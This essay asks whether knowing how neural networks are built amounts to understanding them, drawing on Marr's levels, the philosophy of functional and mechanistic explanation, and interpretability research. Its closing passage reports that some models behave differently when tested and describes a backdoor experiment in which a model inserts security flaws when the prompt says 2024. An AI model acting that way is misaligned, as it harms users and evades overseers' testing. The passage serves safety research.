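# Mechanistic and functional explanations of neural networks, and whether knowing how they are built amounts to understanding them

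## What builders specify and what training adds

An artificial neural network is a program that does arithmetic with a large set of numbers that no programmer chooses. Engineers specify the arithmetic and a rule for adjusting the numbers, and a computer applies the rule to many examples until the output is good enough. Networks made this way recognise faces, play chess and predict the shapes of proteins. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are networks trained mostly on text.

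A network's architecture is its plan of operations, and its weights are the adjustable numbers. The training procedure consists of the data, the goal and the rule for adjusting the weights. The architecture and training procedure together make up the design, which is everything the builders specify.

Researchers disagree about how well anyone understands neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, states that "we do not understand how they work". *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) treats such statements as mystification and answers that people know the mechanism "because we designed and built them". Neither paper disputes how engineers make the networks, but they disagree about how much those facts explain.

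How well people understand a neural network does not settle the separate dispute over whether the network itself understands anything, such as whether a chatbot that writes a poem about bees has any grasp of what a bee is. Engineers understand a pocket calculator completely, but few people would say that the calculator understands numbers. Neuroscientists have only a patchy account of the brain, yet nobody infers that people understand nothing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) treats the two matters separately, first surveying what researchers know about the models' internals and then discussing whether the models understand anything.

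### From one neuron to a trained network

The smallest working part of a network is the artificial neuron, or unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with one more adjustable number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 the total is

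(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.9) + 0.5 = 0.87

The nonlinear function in this example is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. It turns 0.87 into 0.70, which is the unit's activation. A simpler and very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Engineers arrange units in layers, so that the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. Without a nonlinearity, the extra layers would add no computing power, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. The textbook example is "exclusive or", a function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simple kind then in use cannot compute it, but three ReLU units in two layers can. In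 Jurafsky and Martin's version, two units each add the inputs together, the first with a bias of 0 and the second with a bias of −1. The output unit subtracts twice the second unit's activation from the first's. When only one input is 1, the two activations are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. When both inputs are 1, the activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

Nine numbers define this small network, which counts the inputs that are on and cancels the count if it reaches two. People call this kind of description, which is more abstract than a list of the individual multiplications, the network's algorithm. The algorithm is easy to state here because somebody picked the weights by hand to implement it, which nobody does for a network of practical size.

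Training sets the model's weights, and it needs an objective, which is a way of scoring the output. For language models, the basic objective is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one; a common scheme, in Keller and Eisenmann's example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model uses the preceding text to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11, and a probability of 1 gives zero.

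Gradient descent lowers the loss by calculating how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moving every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. Suppose that the right output for the earlier unit, which produced 0.70, was 1. The loss is then −ln 0.70, or about 0.35. For a sigmoid unit with this loss, the slope for each weight is the output minus the target, times the input on that weight. The slopes are −0.15, −0.18 and −0.03 for the three weights and −0.30 for the bias. Subtracting them (a bigger step than engineers would usually take) changes the weights to 0.35, 0.48 and 0.93 and the bias to 0.80. The same inputs now produce 0.79 instead of 0.70.

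A large language model starts from random weights and goes through this prediction and correction trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Nobody decides at any step what a particular weight is for. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher, told the magazine that the work is like growing tomatoes, because a gardener can plant, water and weed skillfully and still have no idea how the plant works.

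### A short program and a very long list of numbers

The part that people write can be very short. *microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a program of about 200 lines that trains a small language model on a list of names and then prints invented ones, without using a machine-learning library. The program reads the data, builds the network, computes the loss and the slopes, and updates the weights. Karpathy's comment at the top reads "This file is the complete algorithm" and describes everything else as efficiency. The network has a single layer and 4,192 weights, which the program sets to small random numbers and then adjusts over 1,000 steps.

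*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with the same broad plan and 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. When it came out in April 2026, it was the largest model whose weights anyone could download, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. It has about 380 million times as many weights as Karpathy's, and reading them at one per second would take about 50,000 years. The company trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

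Karpathy's remark about efficiency oversimplifies a little for a system of this size. DeepSeek's engineers also altered the architecture to keep training numerically stable, and next-token prediction was only the first stage of training. They then trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet a criterion for success. Finally, they trained one model to match the specialists. So the human-written part of an industrial system is much longer than 200 lines, and its objective is more complicated than guessing the next word. Other people can still read that part, and the later stages change the weights by the same kind of small automatic corrections as the first.

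The code used to train a neural network does not explain the finished network. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". SE Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, counts the matrices, gradient descent and the objective among the things people definitely understand, but points out that nobody can tell from the training code what poem a model will write. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) had already made this point about networks that recognise objects in pictures. Fewer than 100 lines of code define such a network, but the paper's authors knew of nobody who felt they grasped how it processes an image once trained.

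### Marr's three levels

Whether this leaves a real gap depends on what a person must know to understand a machine that processes information. David Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued that a complete understanding needs answers at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The top level, the computational level, covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect from a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for them in two piles should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr notes that these conditions define addition.

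The middle level, representation and algorithm, concerns how the device gets its answer. The register has to write numbers in some form and follow some sequence of steps. Thirty-seven is 37 in ordinary numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each form makes some operations easy and others hard. Multiplication, for example, is hard in Roman numerals. Even with the numerals settled, there is usually more than one procedure. One way to multiply 13 by 24 is to work out 13 × 4 and 13 × 20, then add 52 to 260. Another is to keep halving 13, dropping remainders, while doubling 24. This pairs 13, 6, 3 and 1 with 24, 48, 96 and 192, and the final step is to add the doubled numbers that sit beside odd ones, 24 + 96 + 192. Both methods give 312, so it is impossible to tell from the answer alone which one was used.

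The bottom level is the implementation, the physical system that carries out the steps. A child using a pencil and a cash register using transistors may both add by the same method, working from right to left and carrying. Marr's more unusual example is a computer made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that played tic-tac-toe by a standard unbeatable method.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a person can know the top and bottom levels without knowing the middle one. Someone who has built a language model is roughly in that position. At the bottom level, the builder knows the chips, the order of the matrix multiplications and, once training ends, the value of every weight. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a 2023 statement in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, made the same distinction. Anthropic said that its researchers understand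 the mathematics of the trained network exactly, but do not understand why those operations lead to the behaviour they see.

Builders write a network's training objective themselves, and knowing it helps explain how the network behaves. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that tested a prediction drawn from the objective alone. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. When researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

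The experiment also shows the limits of explaining a model by its objective. The objective accounts for the difference in results between 30 and 29, but it doesn't explain how the model counts correctly when it does. "Predict the next token" doesn't mention counting. Marr's account of the register explains why addition is the right operation for a bill, whereas a language model's objective applies equally to sums, sonnets and recipes. Researchers may therefore also need to work out part of the top level for any particular capability, meaning something that the trained network can do.

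Designers leave the middle level to training. In older AI programs people wrote the rules, but the algorithms and representations of a language model are, as Ku and colleagues put it, "not pre-defined". The architecture limits which algorithms are possible but doesn't determine which one the network learns. A network that adds two numbers might have memorised a table of sums, or might carry digits as a child does, or might use a method that no school teaches, and the training code is compatible with all of these. The difference matters in practice because different algorithms tend to break down in quite different ways, as Marr observed of human vision, and a memorised table, for example, fails on any sum it doesn't contain.

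People may disagree about understanding partly because they apply the levels to different things. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that several earlier writers used them to describe the learning process. One analysis of Deep Q-Networks, which learn to choose actions that earn a reward, put the goal of maximising reward at the top, the learning algorithm in the middle, and the architecture and other software choices at the bottom. The builders know all three of these levels because they wrote them. But the algorithm that Barez and colleagues find missing is the one the trained network uses, and knowing the learning algorithm is not enough to identify it.

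### Looking inside

Researchers seeking an explanation at the middle level have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they can record and alter every number in the system. Barez and colleagues recount that around 2015, researchers inspecting individual units in text-processing networks found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, although nobody had designed the networks to track these. The effort to recover learned algorithms from weights and activations is now called mechanistic interpretability.

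Researchers in this field rely on three basic techniques. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's activations. Keller and Eisenmann describe one for truth: researchers recorded activations in Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, while it processed true and false statements, and a probe on the twelfth layer then told new examples apart with 94% accuracy. Keller and Eisenmann take this to mean that the model is determining whether a statement is true, but a probe alone can't establish that, because a layer can contain information that later layers don't use. An ablation tests whether the network uses a component by switching it off, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and observing what the network can no longer do. This can also mislead, as Quanta Magazine reports cases in which other components compensated for the missing one. Activation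 patching copies an internal value from one run into another. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", saves the activation of one component, and pastes it in while the model processes the same sentence about the Colosseum. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information that the model uses to tell the two landmarks apart. Researchers have used this method to find where a network stores certain facts, but have sometimes then found that they could change the same fact by editing a different part of the network.

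## Mechanistic and functional explanation

Probes, ablations and patching give researchers facts about parts of a network. Whether these facts explain what the network does depends on what an explanation of a complicated system must contain. Philosophers debated this question about hearts, brains and factories long before language models existed, and researchers who study networks have borrowed from the two main schools, functional and mechanistic. A functional explanation breaks a capacity down into simpler capacities without specifying what carries them out. A mechanistic explanation also identifies the working parts and traces, step by step, how they produce the result.

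### Functions as roles in a system

In the 1960s, most philosophers of science assumed that saying "the function of the heart is to pump blood" explains why animals have hearts. Robert Cummins (1975) rejected this assumption in *Functional Analysis*. We can't deduce that an animal has a heart from the fact that its blood circulates, because an artificial pump can also circulate blood. In Cummins's view, the heart's pumping explains how the larger system, the body, circulates blood.

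His clearest example is an assembly line, which can make a product because each worker or machine can do one of the tasks involved and they do the tasks in the right order. On his account, we explain a complex capacity by analysing it into simpler ones that add up to it when a system exercises them according to a program, meaning any arrangement that could be drawn as a flow chart. Ideally the analysis continues until the remaining capacities are simple enough for general laws of nature to explain.

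This makes functions relative to an analysis. A part has the function of doing F if it can do F in the system and the analysis correctly explains one of the system's capacities partly by citing that fact. The heart counts as a pump because physiologists cite its pumping when they explain how the body transports oxygen, food and wastes. Hearts also make noise, and Cummins considers a mock analysis in which every part of the circulatory system contributes its own sound to a "circulatory noise". The analysis may be true, but it has little point, because the parts do much the same sort of thing as the whole. He thinks an analysis is more interesting when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the complex one and different in type, which leaves more for the program to explain.

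The three-unit "exclusive or" network does well by this measure for its size. It counts how many inputs are on and cancels the count if it reaches two. Each unit does only simple arithmetic, which is a different kind of task from telling whether exactly one input is on.

Cummins deliberately leaves purposes out of his account of functions. He imagines a stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed. Local people have used it as a sundial for centuries, although nobody put it there for that purpose. He also says that real and intended functions are likely to differ in some systems, including complex computers. This applies well to trained networks, because their designers never assign functions to individual units.

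### Mechanisms and how to test for them

An engineer could draw Cummins's analysis of circulation using symbols for a pump, pipes and filters, and the same diagram would fit a patient with an artificial heart. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) require more of an explanation in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, where they define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting condition and a finishing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this among the three definitions philosophers cite most.

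A mechanistic explanation of the heart includes its chambers and valves. The muscle around a ventricle, one of the two lower chambers, contracts and squeezes the blood inside. The rising pressure shuts the inlet valve and forces open the outlet valve to the artery. Blood flows out, the muscle relaxes, the pressure falls, the outlet valve closes and the chamber refills. Shape and position matter as much as the list of parts, since a working valve fitted backwards would ruin the pump.

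For Machamer and colleagues, a complete description has no gaps between the start and the finish. They call a description a sketch if it has missing steps, and a schema if it leaves out detail that scientists could fill in. Their example of a sketch is a 1953 diagram by the biochemist Paul Zamecnik of how cells make proteins. It showed where the energy came from and where the work took place, but had no step that put the amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, in the right order. In 1954 the molecular biologist James Watson proposed such a step. Amino acids would drop into holes of different shapes along a molecule of RNA, and the order of the holes would fix their order in the protein. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, where proteins are assembled. Biologists later found that this RNA is very similar even in species with very different DNA, so the holes could hardly have varied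 enough to produce so many different proteins.

Machamer and colleagues conclude that a description of a mechanism can make something intelligible without being correct. Neural network researchers can likewise be satisfied by a neat explanation of what a group of units does, even if it is false.

Experiments can expose false explanations. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives the usual account of what they need to show. One variable causally affects another if, in at least some circumstances, an intervention on the first would change the second, provided the intervention doesn't affect the second by some other route. A falling barometer reading accompanies storms but doesn't cause them, because pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm.

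Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) extends the idea to parts and wholes with a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. The heart meets both conditions for circulation, because stopping it stops the blood and making a person run makes it beat faster. Heart sounds meet only the second condition. Running changes them, but muffling them would not affect circulation.

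Researchers can test a neural network's components in two ways. They can give the network a task and record which components respond, and they can ablate or patch those components and see whether performance suffers. A probe provides no evidence of the second kind. When an ablation doesn't harm performance, the result is hard to interpret, for a reason Cummins illustrates with kidneys. Each kidney has the function of clearing waste, but removing one doesn't normally stop the body from clearing its waste, because the other compensates. A network component may likewise have been contributing to the task even if the network performs just as well without it.

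### Whether functional analysis can stand alone

By the 2000s, philosophers had assigned functional analysis to psychology and mechanistic explanation to neuroscience. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued against this division in 2011. Piccinini's short summary of their thesis, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, describes functional analyses as mechanistic explanations with some of the structure left out. Filling in the missing structure makes the analysis a full mechanistic explanation, so on their view psychologists and neuroscientists describe the same mechanisms in different amounts of detail.

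Aliya Rumana's *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (2025) sets out the argument that functional explanations are incomplete. Functional and mechanistic explanations both break a system down and cite an organised set of events inside it, but only mechanistic explanations include the objects that take part in those events. Pumping requires something that pumps, so an account of the pumping alone leaves out part of what the result depends on.

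Daniel Weiskopf, Lawrence Shapiro and other critics accept that every event involves some object but deny that an explanation must always mention it. One of their reasons is that different mechanisms can share one functional organisation (multiple realisation). A generalisation about pumps can hold for pumps made of muscle and pumps made of plastic, and a description of the muscle alone would miss it. Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, also defends psychological explanations that have force "even when nothing is known about the underlying neurological details".

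Shapiro's example, as Rumana retells it, is a 1969 memory experiment by Saul Sternberg. People saw a list of numbers and, after a delay, had to say whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long to answer correctly whether the answer was "yes" or "no". If they had stopped searching as soon as they found a match, "yes" would usually have been faster, so Sternberg inferred that they checked the whole list every time. This seems to explain the response times without mentioning neurons.

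Rumana's view falls between the two camps. An explanation of a general type of behaviour may leave out the parts, because they can differ from case to case. An explanation of a single event should cover everything that made a difference to it, including the parts, unless the question is narrow, such as why a response took this long and no longer. The distinction also applies to neural networks. A researcher studying how language models in general do sums may want an algorithm that many models share, whatever their weights, but explaining why one model gave a wrong answer on one occasion will probably require knowing which of its components were responsible.

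The critics have a good case that functional explanations can be genuine explanations, but these may still be hard to confirm without looking inside the system. Sternberg could use response times as a clue to the hidden steps, but a standard language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, however hard the question is, so its timing is a much weaker clue. The evidence for a functional analysis of a network will often have to come from the network's internal workings, even if the finished analysis doesn't mention them.

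### Three uses of "mechanistic" and three of "function"

Some of the disagreement about networks comes from people using the same words for different things. "Mechanistic" knowledge can mean knowledge of the implementation, which anyone with the code and the weights has. This is roughly what Guest and colleagues mean when they say that people know the mechanism because they built it. It can also mean causal evidence that a certain component affects the output, or knowledge of the learned algorithm, the steps by which the trained network gets from input to output.

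A person could have any of these for the "exclusive or" network without the rest. Someone might know all nine of its numbers without noticing that it counts and cancels. Someone else might silence the second unit and find that the output for two active inputs jumps from 0 to 2 while the other outputs stay the same. This is good causal evidence that the unit matters when both inputs are active, and it fits the idea that the unit cancels a count. But the experimenter still has to think of that idea and check it against the other unit.

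"Function" also has several meanings. It can mean a purpose, such as the one an engineer had in mind. Philosophers also apply it to parts that nobody designed, such as hearts, which exist because of what earlier copies of them did. Ruth Millikan calls functions of this kind "proper functions" to distinguish them from the kind Cummins describes, which are roles within a system. In mathematics, a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and engineers use this sense when they say that a network approximates a function.

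Networks can compute the same mapping with units that play quite different roles. In another three-unit network that computes "exclusive or", one unit subtracts the second input from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with zero. The third unit adds the two results. This network gives the same four answers as the one that counts and cancels, but none of its units counts anything. So a person can know exactly which mathematical function a network computes without knowing what function, in Cummins's sense, any of its units has.

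It is hard to assign purposes to the parts of a trained network. No engineer intended a given unit to do a given job, so the unit looks like the stone on the mosaic. But gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, so the unit has its present weights partly because of what they do. That is arguably closer to Millikan's idea than to a lucky accident. Knowing this still wouldn't be enough to identify what the unit contributes, because a great many weights lowered the loss.

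### Taking a trained network apart

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply this philosophy to neural networks. They want to know a network's functional organisation, meaning the organised activities of the components that matter to its behaviour. They explicitly distinguish this from the architecture that programmers fix before training. A relevant component may be a unit or a layer, but it may also be a circuit or a pattern spread over many units.

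Kästner and Crook criticize the usual practice in explainable AI, which is to use separate tools for separate questions. One tool highlights which parts of an input most influenced a decision, and another finds a change to the input that would have reversed it. Kästner and Crook think these tools are useful but don't enable people to predict what a network will do in unfamiliar conditions. They cite CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlighted the label would have shown that it mattered, but not why. Researchers who studied the model's internals found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and anticipate.

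Kästner and Crook recommend the coordinated strategies of the life sciences as an alternative. Researchers break a behaviour into simpler functions (decomposition), find the parts responsible for each (localisation), and try to rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). Their main case is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team generated images that strongly activated each unit in the first five layers, grouped the units by what they seemed to detect, and traced the connections backwards from a group that appeared to detect curves. Early units responded to simple edges, later ones combined these into lines and rough curves, and the last combined those into curves.

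The team then tried to disprove its explanation by testing whether the units recognised only a few familiar curved objects rather than curves in general. The units responded to curves in artificial test images whatever their colour and whether or not they were filled in, which was evidence against this alternative. Finally, one team member set the weights of a new network by hand to carry out the proposed algorithm, and its units responded to images much as the originals did. The circuit contains about 50,000 weights, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

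The rebuilt circuit is strong evidence that the researchers understood the algorithm, because someone who had misunderstood it would be unlikely to write a working copy. But the circuit covers only one family of features in the early layers of one network, and Kästner and Crook want "holistic" explanations that capture the functional structure of an entire model. They answer the objection that models with many billions of weights are too big for this by arguing that the same patterns recur many times and that researchers can automate some of the work. They hold that networks divide into parts with distinct roles to varying degrees, and that only experiments can show how far a given network does.

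### Four conditions for an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to define precisely which explanations belong to mechanistic interpretability. They accept that people already know essentially everything about a network's implementation, but they want to understand its algorithm, and they set four conditions for an explanation of it.

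The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it explains the network itself. A chatbot is a larger system that may also include a search tool, a calculator, or a procedure for choosing among several answers. An explanation based on the reasoning the chatbot writes out before its answer is about this larger system, so it does not meet this definition.

A mechanistic explanation must be ontic, meaning that it refers only to things that exist. An explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it puts causes and effects in the right order, but it fails this condition because there is no aether. For a network, the condition rules out explanations in terms of features or quantities that merely help people predict its behaviour. The condition is demanding because nobody can see a feature directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that if an explanation keeps predicting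 a network's activations correctly at every layer, it would be a miracle if the things it refers to were unreal.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the process from beginning to end without gaps. The law "all metals expand when heated" covers a hot metal rod, but the mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the atoms vibrate harder, which pushes them further apart and lengthens the rod. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also exclude explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood".

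Fourth, the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. The claim that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves is falsifiable, since the units might not have responded to the artificial curves.

An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be wrong, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a standard for how well it fits the network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer, over some range of inputs. Suppose somebody explains the "exclusive or" network that counts and cancels by saying that it subtracts its inputs from each other. This explanation is behaviourally faithful because it gets all four outputs right. But it isn't explanatorily faithful, because when both inputs are on, it predicts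 first-layer activations of 0 and 0, and the real ones are 2 and 1.

This standard puts Ayonrinde and Jaburi closer to Piccinini and Craver than to the defenders of purely functional explanation, because it requires an explanation to identify where in the network each step happens. The explanation does not have to cover the chips the network runs on.

### What would count as complete

For Cummins, an analysis always explains a particular capacity, so a trained network has no single complete explanation. A language model's ability to add and its ability to rhyme would need separate analyses. A complete explanation of how the model adds would break addition into simpler and simpler steps until it reached operations that need no further analysis, such as multiplying two numbers. The analysis would have to be correct for that model, but it could leave out which units perform which steps. Piccinini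 and Craver would call it a sketch until someone had also identified the components that perform the steps.

A complete record of a network's arithmetic falls short of a mechanistic explanation in Machamer and colleagues' sense, although it seems at first to fit their definition. A computer can record every multiplication and addition between an input and an output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. Anyone who has the weights can produce one. But Machamer and colleagues also hold that scientists can't properly understand a low-level activity apart from its role in the larger mechanism. Their example is the opening of a channel in the wall of a nerve cell, which makes sense only as part of how nerves send signals. A list of multiplications leaves out every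 such role. It also covers only one input, whereas a mechanism works in the same way again and again.

Kästner and Crook set the most ambitious goal, an account of the whole model's functional structure, although they say it needn't describe every weight and that a rougher description is enough for some purposes. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, whether an explanation is complete depends on which inputs it must cover and how precise it must be. Guaranteeing that a model is safe takes more precision than nudging its behaviour in one direction. They also admit that this kind of research depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand most or all of what matters in how such a network works, given a good enough explanation. They offer no argument for the conjecture and ask other researchers to prove or refute it. If it is false, some networks may rely on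 concepts that no human could learn, and even a perfectly faithful explanation would not help people understand them.

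## The argument that knowing the design does not explain the capabilities

Researchers who train language models but say they don't understand them usually rely on the same three-premise argument, though few set it out step by step.

1. The design of a network fixes a space of possible programs and a way of scoring them.
2. Training finds one program in that space.
3. Many programs in the space score alike on the training data and behave differently on other inputs.

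Therefore, the design alone does not say which algorithm the network learned, or how it will behave on new inputs.

A "program" here means the architecture with one particular setting of the weights. The three-unit "exclusive or" network is one program, and different values for its nine numbers would usually give another program.

### How many programs a design allows

The first premise is weak unless the space is large. If an architecture could do only one kind of thing, as a thermostat does, knowing the architecture would nearly determine the algorithm. Two groups of theorems show that neural networks are not limited in this way.

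The older group concerns universal approximation. George Cybenko proved a well-known version in 1989. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error greater than zero, some network with a single layer of sigmoid units between its input and output stays within that margin of the function over the whole range. Other mathematicians soon extended the result to units that use many other nonlinear functions, including the ReLU.

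Squaring a number between 0 and 1 shows how this works. The graph of a ReLU unit is flat and then rises in a straight line, so adding several units together produces a chain of straight segments, with a bend wherever another unit switches on. Two units are enough for a rough version:

0.5 × ReLU(x) + 1 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

This is exactly right at 0, 0.5 and 1, and off by at most 0.0625 between those points. Ten units with evenly spaced bends reduce the largest error to 0.0025, and a hundred reduce it to 0.000025.

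The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that the network will be a practical size or that gradient descent will find them. In the squaring example, the weights come from calculating the slopes by hand. The guarantee also covers only the chosen range of inputs. Given the number 3, which is outside that range, the two-unit network returns 4 instead of 9.

The second group of theorems concerns step-by-step procedures. A system is Turing complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it could carry out any computation a computer can. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current large language models, can't do this in a single pass because it sends the text through a fixed number of layers. But a model that writes out intermediate steps runs the transformer again for each new token and reads back what it has written, so the text serves as working memory.

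William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2024 how a transformer used in this way can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules. Each token the transformer writes records the symbol the machine wrote in one step, the direction it moved and its new state. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's position on the tape. It then looks back to the last time the machine was there, reads the symbol it left, and applies the matching rule.

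The weights in this proof are also constructed by hand rather than learned, and the proof assumes that the text can grow without limit and that the network's numbers become more precise as it does. Real models have limited text length and fixed numerical precision. The theorems show that a network's arithmetic isn't too simple to implement an interesting algorithm, but they don't show that any trained network implements one, just as knowing that a laptop can run any program doesn't reveal which programs are on it.

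Fixing a network's size still leaves many ways to set its weights. If each of the 4,192 weights in Karpathy's small network could take only two values, the number of possible settings would have 1,262 digits. Some of these settings are equivalent, because swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change what the network computes, but too many would remain for anyone to examine them all.

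Engineers can design a network so that its learned algorithm is easier to find. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace. This made the models less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They obtained circuits that people could follow, but they still had to look inside the networks to find them.

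### What training picks out

The second premise seems obvious, but it suggests an objection to the conclusion. Training is a mechanical procedure, and if engineers fix the random starting weights, the order of the examples and the details of the hardware and software, they can get the same weights every time. The design, with those details filled in, determines the program completely, so it may seem odd to say that it leaves anything open.

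A recipe can determine a result without explaining it. SE Gyges describes gradient descent as a search, and repeating the search only produces the same long list of numbers.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. The piece makes a similar point using a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a corner. The laws of physics determine how the differential moves, but someone who asks how it works wants to know about the gears, and an answer about quantum fields would not help.

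A theory of training would be a better reply to the argument. If gradient descent always found the shortest program that fitted the data, someone could in principle work out the learned algorithm from the data and the objective, without inspecting the network. SE Gyges thinks networks do tend towards the simplest solution available, but that the simplest solution to a complicated problem may still be too complicated for anyone to hold in mind.

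A tendency of this kind would also have to be precise enough for researchers to predict particular algorithms in advance. No theory yet makes this possible for large language models, and researchers have found small networks with nearly the same design that learned different algorithms for the same task. The argument therefore depends partly on what researchers currently know, and a good enough theory of training would weaken it.

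### Equal scores and different behaviour

A small calculation supports the third premise. Three on/off inputs can be combined in eight ways, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules that give a yes or no for each combination. If the training data include six of the eight combinations, four rules fit the data perfectly and differ only on the remaining two. All four get the same score, so something else must determine which one training settles on, such as the starting weights or the way the architecture makes some rules easier to reach.

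Chess is a more complicated example. Suppose two engines learn from the same collection of positions, each labelled with the best move. One memorises the collection. The other looks three moves ahead, counts the pieces left on each side and chooses the line that comes out best. If no position in the collection depends on anything more than three moves away, both engines pick the best move for every position in it and get identical scores.

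An opponent who knew the difference would play the two engines differently. An odd opening would be enough to beat the first. There are about 119 million ways to play the first three moves on each side, so a game soon leaves any stored collection, and the engine then has no stored move to play. The second engine can handle odd openings, but it will take a pawn offered as bait if the punishment comes on the fourth move. A third engine that looked five moves ahead would choose the same moves as the other two in positions from the collection, but it would decline the pawn. Knowing that engineers trained all three to choose good moves wouldn't help the opponent decide which plan to use.

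*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites research on image networks that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Fingers were a good clue because many of the photographs showed anglers with their catch, but they would not help identify a fish in a river. Someone who studied the photographs carefully might have noticed that this shortcut was available, but would still have had to examine the networks to learn whether they used it.

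Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement gives the example of chatbots saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, an error people noticed in 2024. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked a small Llama model the same question and looked at which parts of it were most active. They had previously linked some of the strongest activations to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. When they suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

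Chapter 9, verse 11 comes after chapter 9, verse 9. For pairs such as 9.2 and 9.5, verses and decimals have the same order, so a model that mixed up the two would often be right. The experiment is good evidence that the activations pushed the model toward the wrong answer here, but it doesn't show how the model compares decimals when it gets them right.

The usual safeguard is to test a network on examples kept out of its training. This would quickly expose the chess engine that had memorised its collection, but it would distinguish the three-move engine from the five-move one only if the test contained a deep enough trap. Test photographs of fish, similarly, often come from the same sort of source as the training photographs. Barez and colleagues add that test questions leak into training text gathered from the web, and that some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

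Barez and colleagues illustrate the danger with an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove this behavior. Barez and colleagues think this is probably because the model already behaved well on examples that didn't mention 2024, so training had almost nothing to correct. A safe model would have scored about the same. Yet a simple probe of the network's internals could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

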